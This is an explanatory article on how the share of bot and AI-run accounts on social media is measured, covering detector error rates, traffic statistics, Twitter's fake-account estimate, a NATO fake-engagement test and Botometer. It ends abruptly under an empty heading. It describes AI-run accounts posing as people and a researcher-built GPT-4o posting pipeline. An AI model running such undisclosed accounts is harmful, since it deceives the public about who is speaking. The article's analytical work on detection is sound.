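# AI-run accounts on social media: how their share is measured and whether they change public opinion

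## What counts as an AI bot, and what its share is a share of

A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or mostly, posting, replying, liking or following through the same kind of profile a person would have. Social bots spread on Twitter (now X) after its founding in 2006, and for years most of them were crude, repeating prewritten messages. An operator can now connect an account to a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, and let it do the writing. These newer accounts are called AI-run accounts. Researchers, platforms and security firms mostly ask how much of what people see online comes from these accounts, and whether these accounts change public opinion.

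Answers to the first question vary a great deal, partly because people use "bot" to mean different things. Ng (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, surveyed the research and concluded that no universal definition exists. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) attributes some of the disagreement about the size of the problem to companies, researchers and journalists using overlapping but different definitions. Everyday use is even looser. In *Bot or not* (2020), Twitter complained that people were calling users bots when they merely preferred to stay anonymous, and that politicians were using the word to discredit critics.

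### Kinds of account

The most workable definition considers only what controls the account. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) defines a bot as an account that software controls exclusively or predominantly, whatever its purpose, so researchers can count bots without guessing at motives. But this definition also includes accounts that hardly anyone objects to, such as @pentametron, which searched Twitter for posts that happened to be in iambic pentameter and paired them into couplets. Some helpful bots now carry a label. In March 2026, Reddit announced an "App" tag for automated accounts whose developers have registered them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

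AI-run accounts are social bots whose posts or replies come from a language model. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a drive against automated replies. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, objected to using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, describes an earlier network that the researchers Yang and Menczer analysed.

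The person running an AI-assisted account uses a language model to write some or all of the posts. For example, a consultant might have a chatbot draft a LinkedIn update and publish it under her own name. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, found such writing annoying but declined to act against it. He explains in Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* that the company is concerned with whether a live human is behind the account.

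Some fake accounts use no automation. The best-known operator of such accounts is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that reportedly paid hundreds of people to post under invented identities. Journalists often called its accounts "Russian bots". Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, object to this usage and propose "sockpuppet" for accounts that people operate by hand. They found the same confusion in academic work, including a 2017 experiment whose "bots" the experimenter ran manually. A broader term, "inauthentic account", covers any account that misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or a program operates it.

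The boundaries between these kinds are unclear. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who schedules tweets in advance is partly a bot, and whether a BBC account is one if it posts automatically with occasional supervision. They point out that no one has settled how much automation makes an account a bot. During the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their real profiles for automated campaigning, so software acted under their names. On Reddit, a moderator who types every comment but uses a script for chores might end up with the "App" tag. Because the word "mostly" in the definition requires judgement, two careful teams could classify the same account differently.

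Language models changed what bots can do with words. The typical social bot that Gorwa and Guilbeault described in 2018 followed a hard-coded script. It posted set messages or copied other users in a predictable way, and it could not hold a conversation. *Social Bots* (2017) similarly describes operators who could automate behaviour cheaply while people still steered the content. By 2022, Ferrara had noted bots that used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce short, genuine-looking texts. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe bots that adapt both their language and their behaviour to pass as human. Analysts could once expose a crude network by searching for the same sentence under many names, but a model can phrase one point in many different ways and respond to a specific stranger's argument. Findings about scripted bots, which make up much of the older literature, therefore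 do not automatically hold for AI-run accounts.

### Automation, deception and AI authorship

The kinds of account above differ in three separate ways: whether software runs the account, whether the account misleads people about its operator, and whether a language model writes the posts.

| Account | Software runs it | It misrepresents its operator | A language model writes the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
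| Scripted bot posing as a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-run account posing as a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openly labelled helpful bot | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| AI-assisted account under a real name | No | No | Some or all |
| Human-run fake account | No | Yes | Sometimes |

A measuring method generally measures one of these columns. X tested two such methods within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test of whether a human runs a suspect profile. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026), published the following month, describes labels that show whether AI generated a post and how the post's author used AI. The consultant with her chatbot draft should pass the liveness check and receive an AI label. A scripted bot that reposts storm warnings should fail the check, but nothing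 in its text would justify a label.

Neither test shows whether an account is deceptive. One of Reddit's checks uses passkeys, which require someone to perform a physical action on a device. PPC Land notes that this cannot establish whether one person or several run different accounts, so a worker at a troll farm could pass the check for every account they run.

Evidence about deception comes from other sources, such as a feature that has let X users look up the country an account operates from since November 2025. *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) lists some of the results. "MAGA Nation", with nearly 400,000 followers, turned out to operate from Eastern Europe, and "Republicans Against Trump", with nearly a million, from Austria. An account's location can cast doubt on who it pretends to be, but it is not evidence that software runs the account.

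Much confusion in public debate comes from measuring one property and reporting another. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), written for the detection company GPTZero, reports that the company's tool flagged over 18% of scanned social media posts as AI. That figure concerns AI-written text and is not the share of bots, since it includes posts by people who write with AI assistance and leaves out scripted bots.

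### How detectors err

Detectors also make mistakes, and three terms describe them. The false-positive rate is the share of humans whom a detector flags as bots. Recall is the share of bots that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. All three terms also apply to text, with human-written and AI-written passages in place of humans and bots.

The difference between recall and precision is easiest to see in counts. Ferrara's survey includes a 2017 study of older Twitter bots by Varol and colleagues. Their detector had a false-positive rate of 15% and missed 11% of the bots, so its recall was 89%. These rates treat human annotators' judgements as correct, though the annotators may be wrong. The table applies the rates to an invented population of 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots.

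| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bots | 445 | 55 | 500 |
| Humans | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,870 | 8,130 | 10,000 |

Precision here is 445 out of 1,870, or about 24%. The detector finds nearly nine in ten bots, but about three in four of the accounts it flags belong to people, because people so outnumber bots that even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. If half of the 10,000 accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 86%. Precision measured on a test set rich in bots is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where bots are rare, and a customer whose vendor quotes only recall can't tell how likely a flagged account is to be a bot.

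### The four denominators

Even with perfect detection, the share of "bot activity" would depend on the total it is measured against. Published shares use at least four totals: requests to web servers, accounts, posts, and views.

Most people have in mind a share of accounts, but the figure depends on which accounts are counted. Meta's figure of about 4%, which Fowler quotes, is the share of its services' monthly users that are fake, and fake accounts need not be automated. Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Ng put the average at about 20% among users who discussed seven global events online. These numbers do not necessarily conflict, since a heated public event may well attract more bots than an ordinary day on the platform.

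Bots' share of posts differs from their share of accounts because bots and people post at different rates. In a study of the 2018 US midterm elections that Ferrara summarises, researchers classified 21.1% of accounts as bots, and those accounts produced 30.6% of the tweets. For the 2016 presidential election, the shares were 14.4% and about 18.5%. The result also depends on which posts are counted. Pew Research Center (2018) looked only at tweets that linked to popular websites and attributed 66% of the links to suspected bots. All of these results predate bots whose posts are written by language models.

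News reports tend to repeat a fraction without saying what it is a fraction of. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) relayed a company's finding, from a study of the race for governor of Georgia, that up to 1 in 4 replies on X came from inauthentic accounts. That figure is a share of replies in the conversation about one race, and the maximum comes from periods such as debate week. The finding doesn't show what share of X's accounts are inauthentic, or what share are run by AI, since people may run inauthentic accounts too.

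Views come closest to measuring influence, since a post that nobody sees cannot persuade anyone. The relevant figure is exposure, the number of times real people were shown a post, which outsiders can rarely measure. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount a dispute over Russian-linked Facebook pages from the 2016 election. Researchers estimated that people had seen the pages' posts more than a hundred million times, but critics replied that automated accounts might have generated some of those views.

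Bots' share of a platform can vary widely depending on whether it is measured in accounts, posts or views. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots and 950 are people, so bots are 5% of accounts. If each bot posts 20 times a day and each person posts twice, bots write 1,000 of the 2,900 daily posts, or about 34%. If each bot post gets 5 views, because few people follow bots, and each human post gets 100, bots get 5,000 of the 195,000 daily views, or under 3%.

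The order of those results depends on the assumptions. If each bot post drew 500 views, perhaps because the platform's ranking system favoured it, bots would account for about 72% of all views while still making up only 5% of accounts. Neither the account share nor the post share shows how much of people's attention the bots get.

Web requests have the least to do with social media. A request is a single call to a server for a page, an image or some data, and security and hosting companies have reported that bots make more than half of them. Fowler's essay opens with that statistic and moves immediately to a late-night argument with a stranger's account. That step also lends support to the dead internet theory, the belief that bots now produce most of what is online. Gorwa and Guilbeault examined such reports in 2018 and found that the "bots" were crawlers and scrapers, programs that fetch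 pages for search engines and similar services but have no profiles and post nothing.

Crawlers can add traffic to the invented platform without changing any of its other numbers. Suppose its 1,000 accounts generate 200,000 requests a day and crawlers make another 250,000. Automated programs then make more than half of the requests, but bots still hold 50 of the 1,000 accounts, or 5%.

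## Counts by companies that see the traffic

Web security firms can see details of a visit that outside researchers can't. Cloudflare, the source of the most recent "more than half" headlines, relays requests between visitors and its customers' websites and filters out attacks. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, an article by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on the company's blog, says that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. Imperva, which belongs to the French group Thales, and HUMAN Security do similar filtering for their customers. Social media companies can see the log-ins, phone numbers and devices behind their accounts, which outside researchers can't.

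### How a request gets labelled as automated

To work out whether a person or a program sent a request, a firm can start with the user-agent string, a line of text that normally comes with the request and names the software that sent it. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, gives its name there. But anyone can write any name in that line. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of crawler requests made under the names ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from somewhere else. Malicious bots often pose as ordinary browsers instead. In 2025, 41% of their traffic was labelled as Chrome, according to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026).

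Companies can check the name a crawler gives against its network address. Cloudflare lists a crawler as "verified" only if its address matches its operator or it carries a cryptographic signature. An address can also show that a supposed home user is connecting from a data centre. Bot operators get round this with residential proxies, services that route traffic through ordinary people's phones and home connections.

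Firms also examine the visitor's software. Cloudflare compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints, the combinations of technical details that particular tools leave behind. It can also run a small hidden script in the visitor's browser to detect headless browsers, which are browsers controlled by a program and run without a visible window.

Cloudflare relies mainly on behaviour to detect bots. Most of its detections come from a machine-learning model that uses the request and the session around it to estimate how likely the visitor is to be human. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that a cookie tracks each user's pattern of requests, so the system mistakes fewer real people for bots. Every request gets a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human).

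Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics site, counts scores below 30 as bots and all others as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. A change to the model can therefore move the published bot share even if the traffic stays the same. This may have happened on 24 September 2026, when the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points and stayed up. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) notes that the jump appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and attributes it to a probable change in classification.

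The labels err in both directions. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. Thales warns that its figures for AI traffic cover only programs that identify themselves or trigger a security rule, and believes much more goes unverified.

### The halfway mark

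On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Tom's Hardware reported the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans in *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Weiss and colleagues wrote that more than half of internet traffic was now non-human.

The 57.5% is a share of requests for HTML pages only, according to the label on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*. HTML is the file that holds a page's text and structure. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its images, scripts and fonts, and a phone app may load new content without requesting an HTML page. Many crawlers request only the HTML. People still made 66% of requests of all kinds that June, according to heise online's *Bots übernehmen Internet früher als gedacht*.

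The June figures for bots, 57.5% of page requests and about 35% of all requests, can both be right if people's devices sent roughly two and a half times as many requests per page as bots did. Bots' share of all requests is also rising. FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of around 30% in September 2025, and TechnologyChecker puts the third quarter of 2026 at 35.5%.

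Prince's claim of a "first time" is hard to reconcile with his own company's data. Cloudflare's review of 2025 divides requests for HTML pages among people, AI bots, Googlebot and all other bots. At the start of that year, the "other" bots alone made half the requests, and people made about 43%. On 2 December, people made 47% and bots of all kinds made 53%. By these figures, bots already made more requests than people in January 2025, and the human share in June 2026 was about the same as it had been then. The two series may use somewhat different classifications, and Prince conceded that the data was "a bit messy" and that he couldn't say when bots overtook people. Even so, his announcement is poor evidence of an abrupt change in June.

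Other firms found that automated traffic overtook human traffic earlier. Thales counted 53% of traffic as automated in 2025, and Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 51% for 2024. Stu Solomon of HUMAN Security told MediaPost that about half of the traffic his company sees is "no longer human" (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026).

| Source and period | What the firm counts | Automated share |
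|---|---|---:|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All web requests | 35.5% |
| Thales, 2025 | Web traffic that Thales observes | 53% |
| HUMAN Security, report of March 2026 | Traffic that HUMAN observes | About 50% |

Such averages depend heavily on which industries a company's customers are in. In Thales's figures, the automated share of traffic ranges from about 26% on gambling sites to 84% on entertainment and arts sites.

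### What the automated visitors do

Thales counted 53% of traffic as automated and classed 40 of those 53 percentage points as "bad bots". These include scrapers that copy content without permission, programs that try stolen passwords, and scalpers that buy up stock for resale. The other 13 points were harmless automation, such as search engines and AI crawlers.

Prince attributed the June crossing to AI agents, programs that browse and act on a user's behalf, but the available breakdowns suggest they played a smaller part. HUMAN Security found that across 2025, 67.5% of AI-driven traffic came from crawlers gathering training data and 31.9% from scrapers fetching current information, such as prices or news, for AI products, leaving less than 1% for agents. Agent traffic grew nearly eightyfold in a year but was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic by December. By TechnologyChecker's count,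 visits made in response to a user's question were under 4% of AI crawling on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026. Some agents use an ordinary browser and may not be counted in these categories, so the true figure could be higher.

In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM engineer Rynne Whitnah attributes much of the 57% to scraping and search indexing that have gone on for years. Sandi Besen, also an engineer at IBM, adds that a research agent may run about 20 searches to answer one person's question. All of those requests count as automated.

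Hardly any of this data shows who posts on social media. HUMAN found that 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages, and that over 95% of all AI-driven traffic went to retailers, streaming and media companies, and travel firms. Thales' breakdown covers 19 industries but not social media.

Counting requests would be a bad way to find AI-run accounts, even on a social network's own servers. An account can post 20 replies a day with few requests, while a person scrolling through videos for an hour may generate hundreds. Traffic from a troll-farm worker typing on a phone is human, and automated software that works through a real phone on a home connection may well be classified as human too.

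Crawlers can also overload a social site without posting anything. In a comment under the Tom's Hardware article, the owner of a small, decades-old message board said crawlers downloaded tens of gigabytes a day and repeatedly knocked the site offline, until the board required an account to view its pages.

All three firms sell protection against the traffic they count. Thales' recommendations name Imperva's bot-protection product several times, and HUMAN Security (2026) advertises itself as a "trust layer" for telling good AI agents from bad ones. Cloudflare sells bot management and tools that help publishers charge AI companies for access. This commercial interest affects which numbers the firms announce, but it doesn't make the counts false, and Cloudflare publishes the less dramatic 35% alongside the 57%. Thales reports that the AI-driven bot requests it blocks each day rose from 2 million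 to 25 million, but notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots during the same year, so part of the rise may reflect the wider coverage.

### Twitter's "under 5%"

A social media company can connect activity to an account, which web security firms generally can't. In the best-known estimate based on this access, Twitter told investors for years before its sale in 2022 that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its users. It later specified "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in on a given day through Twitter's website or an app able to show advertisements.

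Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, outlined the method in a series of posts in May 2022. Each quarter, staff randomly sampled thousands of daily users' accounts. Several reviewers judged whether each one broke Twitter's rules on spam and manipulation. They could consult private data, including network addresses, phone numbers, locations and what the account did while active. Agrawal argued that outsiders could not reproduce the estimate without this information.

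Elon Musk had agreed in April to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. In May he put the deal "on hold" over the 5% figure and suggested that the real share might be 20% or higher. When he tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. In his countersuit, he complained that reviewers checked only 100 accounts a day and that Twitter had not explained their standards.

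The complaint about sample size was weak. A hundred accounts a day is about 9,000 a quarter. If 5% of a random sample that large are fake, the margin of error from sampling is about half a percentage point either way. The size of the user base hardly affects that margin, even at more than 200 million.

Musk's complaint about standards was stronger, because a larger sample cannot correct for reviewers who overlook good fakes. If the reviewers never mistook a real user for a fake, they would have had to miss three of every four fakes to find 5% when the true share was 20%. That seems like a lot for people who could see phone numbers and network addresses, but Twitter never published a test of how many fakes its reviewers caught. In its annual report for 2021, Twitter acknowledged that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the actual number could be higher.

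Twitter designed the 5% estimate to tell advertisers and investors how many of the users they were paying for were real, and it covered only monetizable users. A bot that posted only through Twitter's programming interface, and never opened the website or an app with advertisements, could fill people's feeds without being counted in either the spam accounts or the total. Twitter also excluded accounts it had already identified as spam. In a whistleblower complaint that August, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, argued that the company's measure left out millions of active accounts.

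The court never ruled on the dispute, because Musk returned to his original offer in early October 2022, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, and completed the purchase on 27 October. Neither side's evidence on prevalence was tested in court, including the outside estimates that Musk's team had commissioned. Even at trial, the judge could have ruled for Twitter without working out how many bots it had, because under the contract an error in Twitter's filings would have released Musk only if it seriously damaged the value of the business.

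### Fake accounts removed and fake accounts remaining

Meta reached its estimate of about 4%, which Fowler quotes, in a similar way. In its filings, Meta has described using judgement to review a limited sample of accounts. Its category of false accounts has included personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet, as well as accounts intended for spam. Meta separately estimates duplicate accounts, which are second profiles of real users. Some accounts in the 4% have a person behind them, and some bots may have passed review, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of automated accounts.

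Platforms also publish the number of fake accounts they remove. Facebook removed about 2.2 billion in the first three months of 2019, up from about 1.2 billion in the previous quarter. It had roughly 2.4 billion monthly users at the time and estimated that about 5% of them were fake. Most of the removed accounts had never become active users, because Facebook caught them within minutes of registration.

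Removal totals depend on how many fake accounts register, while prevalence also depends on how long they last. Suppose a million fake accounts register on one network every day and last an hour each, so about 42,000 exist at any moment. On another network only 10,000 register daily, but they last 100 days, so a million exist at any moment. In a steady state, the first network removes a hundred times as many accounts as the second but has only about 4% as many at any moment. A rise in removals alone can't show whether detection improved or more fake accounts registered.

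Platforms don't publish comparable totals. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) compared the platforms' reports in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. TikTok had the fullest reports, with account removals and details of the covert influence operations it had found. Meta gave removals for Facebook but not for Instagram. YouTube and Bluesky released partial annual figures. X published nothing new during the test period, and its latest report covered 2024.

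X has instead added country labels to individual accounts. These help users check a particular account, though X cautions that recent travel or a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, can make a label wrong. To estimate how common false locations are, someone would have to draw a random sample of accounts and compare each label with where the account claims to be. The 42,000 chatbot accounts that X removed in July 2026 are another removal total, which does not show how many remained.

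Reddit's measures have similar limits as sources of data. A count of its "App" tags would give only a minimum number of automated accounts, since it would miss bots that pose as people. Reddit asks only accounts it suspects to prove that a human is present. Even if it published how many fail, the failure rate would cover only those accounts and would depend on how Reddit selected them.

### Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

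An outsider can buy fake accounts and likes, then watch how many the platform removes. Because the buyer already knows they are fake, the test doesn't rely on the platform's judgement. The NATO centre has run such a test repeatedly since 2019.

In the latest round, between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten commercial sellers. The orders brought in 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and the researchers traced the engagement to 30,011 accounts. They measured how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and checked whether the accounts still existed after five.

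| Platform | Average price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

TikTok has two values in the last column because the researchers' text and table disagree. On either figure, most of the engagement survived.

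On average the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. VKontakte, a Russian network, accounts for some of the increase; the average for the other six platforms is about 43%. Sellers also delivered more slowly. About 76.5% of the orders arrived within three days, down from 96% the year before, which the researchers take as a sign of better defences.

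An account's fake engagement can remain after the platform removes the account. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Readers of those posts would still have seen inflated counts, whatever the platform reported about removals.

The accounts are also very cheap to replace. X removed 82 in every 100, the best result outside Russia, but an operator could buy 82 new ones for about a euro, at 1.3 cents each. Ten euros bought 156,000 fake views on X. Other fake engagement there cost more than before, and X's standard package of likes, comments, views and followers was the most expensive, while Bluesky's was the cheapest. The total cost of the main test is less certain, because the researchers give it as €252 but give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements.

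In the advertising test, the team bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up themselves on X. The platforms' own advertising systems distributed the posts, which received 206,234 views and 200 likes for about €130. The team then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, while TikTok let through none.

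Most of the accounts for sale were old-style spam bots built to inflate counts, so the removal rates are weak evidence about AI-run accounts that hold conversations. The team also built a system closer to those accounts, using prompts stored in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, an image generator illustrated them, and commercial software published them on all the tested platforms without further human help. When the team bought the same engagement for AI-generated and handmade posts, it arrived faster on the AI posts on X and Instagram and faster on the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The platforms showed no consistent ability to hold back the AI posts.

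The removal rates are a close but inexact measure of recall. The researchers recorded whether an account was still available, so an account deleted by its seller would count as a removal by the platform. Accounts sold in bulk are also probably easier to catch than those an operator builds up carefully for private use. The test cannot measure the prevalence of fakes, because nobody knows how many each platform had to begin with. TikTok's 4% removal rate means that its defences left nearly all of these accounts up, but its total number of fakes could be small or large.

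User reports did little to help. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of them within five days, the best result, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings. It pointed to its improved removal rate and took down the fake engagement on a sample of posts the researchers had sent it, but left it up on the posts they had not sent.

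## Classifying accounts from outside

Outside researchers have to judge an account by what the platform makes public: the account's profile, its posts and their timing, and the other accounts it follows, mentions or reposts. Twitter shared this data freely for years, so most academic work on bots is about Twitter.

The best-known detection program is Botometer, from Indiana University, which was released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reported that the program had received over one million requests since its release. Anyone with a Twitter account could enter a username and get a score, and researchers could submit accounts in bulk.

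### How Botometer scores an account

The developers began with accounts that someone had already labelled as bots or people. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) used about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people. Another team had caught the bots with honeypots, which are decoy accounts meant to attract spammers.

Botometer downloaded up to 200 of each account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account. It converted these and the account's profile into 1,150 numbers, called features, in six groups.

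| Group | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account, digits in the username, default picture |
| Contacts | Popularity and language of the accounts it retweets or mentions |
| Network | How densely retweets and mentions connect the accounts around it |
| Timing | Gaps between tweets, retweets and mentions |
| Language | Length of tweets, proportions of verbs and other parts of speech |
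| Sentiment | Happiness scores of the words, use of emoticons |

A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then turned the features into a score. Each tree sorts accounts through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than two months old. The software builds the trees itself, choosing the questions that best separate the bots from the people in the examples. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. The score is the fraction of trees that classify the account as a bot, so an account classified as a bot by 62 trees scores 0.62.

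Such a score is a fraction of trees and does not mean that 62% of accounts with that score are bots. According to *Social Bots*, a 2024 handbook chapter by the tool's developers, this mistake was so common that they changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5.

To count bots, a researcher also needs a threshold, the score above which an account is classified as a bot. Varol and colleagues tried many thresholds on the labelled accounts and kept the one that classified the most accounts correctly. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), the study behind the figure of 21.1% for the 2018 midterms, used 0.3, where earlier studies had used 0.5. The tool's developers had since recalibrated the scores, and 0.3 on the new version was meant to be as sensitive as 0.5 on the old one. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the tool was used.

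Botometer separated the honeypot bots from people well, with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The honeypot bots were several years old, so Varol and colleagues also tested the tool on newer accounts they had labelled by hand, and the AUC fell to 0.85. A version they trained and tested on both sets together reached 0.94.

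The hand labels also have problems. With the help of four volunteers, the researchers marked 3,000 public profiles as human, bot or undecided. The annotators had examples but no precise instructions, and they spent a little over half a minute on each account. Two people who labelled the same account agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.41. Botometer agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

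Varol and colleagues said these figures justified "high confidence" in the labels, which seems generous. In their defence, they had drawn equal numbers of accounts from every part of the score range, so the sample contained many more doubtful cases than Twitter as a whole. Even so, if two people often disagree about whether an account is a bot, a program trained on their labels can't resolve the disagreement.

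The program was especially likely to misclassify people as bots if they were unusually active, tweeted in several languages or used other apps that posted to Twitter for them. It also made errors on organisations' accounts, since several employees and scheduling software may share one account.

Later versions added more examples and more kinds of bot. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) introduced the fourth version, which has six specialised classifiers for fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, accounts that imitate grassroots support, financial bots and other bots. Separate classifiers make sense because a fake follower that never tweets has little in common with a spammer that tweets all day.

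### Using text, connections and coordination

Other researchers replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks. Text-based classifiers use a language model to turn an account's posts or profile into a list of numbers that reflects its style and topics. A second program learns from labelled accounts which lists tend to belong to bots.

Graph-based classifiers treat accounts as points and follows, mentions or retweets as lines between them. A graph neural network describes each account with a set of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of its neighbours, so the final description depends partly on the accounts connected to it. An operator can rewrite a profile quickly but has less control over who follows back. Still, some operators have built normal-looking connections, and Twitter's limits on data requests made follower lists slow to collect.

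Researchers can also search for groups of accounts that behave alike, which requires no labelled examples. If 100 accounts keep sharing the same links within minutes of each other, they stand out as a group even if each account looks ordinary on its own. People can coordinate too, so a suspicious group is not necessarily automated. The signals that expose one group may not help find another.

### Estimates from before ChatGPT

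Researchers and journalists still quote three estimates that came from feature-based classifiers like Botometer.

| Study | Date of the tweets | Accounts covered | Estimated bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Three months from October 2015 | 14 million active English-language accounts | 9% to 15% of accounts |
| Bessi and Ferrara | September and October 2016 | 2.8 million accounts that tweeted about the US election | About 15% of accounts and 19% of tweets |
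| Ng and Carley | 2018 to 2021 | About 200 million users across seven events | About 20% of users on average |

Varol and colleagues counted an account as active if it had tweeted at least 200 times in total and 90 times in the three months, so their result leaves out people who mostly read. The range of 9% to 15% comes from scoring the same 14 million accounts with differently trained versions of Botometer. The estimate was 9% when Botometer was trained only on the old honeypot bots, up to 15% when it was trained only on the newer, hand-labelled accounts, and in between when it was trained on mixtures of the two.

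The newer bots were harder to tell from people. In one of the mixed models, most honeypot bots scored around 0.9, while the newer ones scored around 0.6. A program trained only on the honeypot bots missed many of the newer ones. The gap between 9% and 15% amounts to about 840,000 accounts, which were classified as bots or people depending on the examples used to train the program.

The true share could therefore lie outside the range, which is not a margin of error. Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, because the annotators may have mistaken some sophisticated bots for people. The annotators and the program may also have mistaken some people for bots, which would make the estimate too high.

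Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara published their estimate in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* the week of the vote. They collected 20.7 million tweets with election hashtags and keywords. Twitter's limits prevented them from scoring all 2.8 million accounts, so they ran Botometer on the 50,000 most active. Of these, 7,183, or 14.4%, scored above 0.5. Those accounts had posted about 18.5% of the tweets from the 50,000.

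Bessi and Ferrara then applied roughly these percentages to all the other accounts, and estimated that 400,000 bots had written 3.8 million tweets, or 19% of the conversation. The estimate of the number of bots relies heavily on extrapolation, because the 50,000 accounts were under 2% of the total. They were also the busiest, and Botometer treats heavy activity as a sign of automation, so the share of bots among the other 98% was probably lower. The tweet estimate relies less on extrapolation, since the 50,000 accounts had written about 60% of the tweets. The accounts that Botometer flagged wrote 2.3 million tweets, or about 11% of the conversation, and the rest of the 19% is extrapolated.

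Ng and Kathleen Carley, both at Carnegie Mellon University, used far more data, about 5 billion tweets on subjects that included elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the pandemic, and the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. They ran BotHunter, another random-forest detector, and counted users who scored above 0.7 as bots. Bots averaged 21.9% of users across events and reached 43% for the 2020 US election.

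They found this consistent with Elon Musk's claim that at least 20% of Twitter users were bots. But Musk was talking about all Twitter users, and people who tweet about an election or a new superhero film are not a random sample of them. Ng also recommends using 20% as a baseline and watching events above it for manipulation. However, the shares varied by about 10 percentage points around the average, so 30% would not have been unusual among these seven events.

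All three estimates are out of date because they describe Twitter before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before Musk's changes to the platform. They are still cited as though they were current. For example, Wang and colleagues opened their 2026 paper on AI-run accounts with the 9% to 15% estimate, in the present tense.

Ng and Carley report that BotHunter again classified 20% of users as bots in newer data, from 2023 to 2025, and they conclude that detectors still work. Scripted bots haven't gone away, since an operator who only wants to repost headlines doesn't need a language model. But a detector would also give a steady 20% if it missed every AI-run account and kept flagging the same sorts of users as before.

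### What the benchmarks measure

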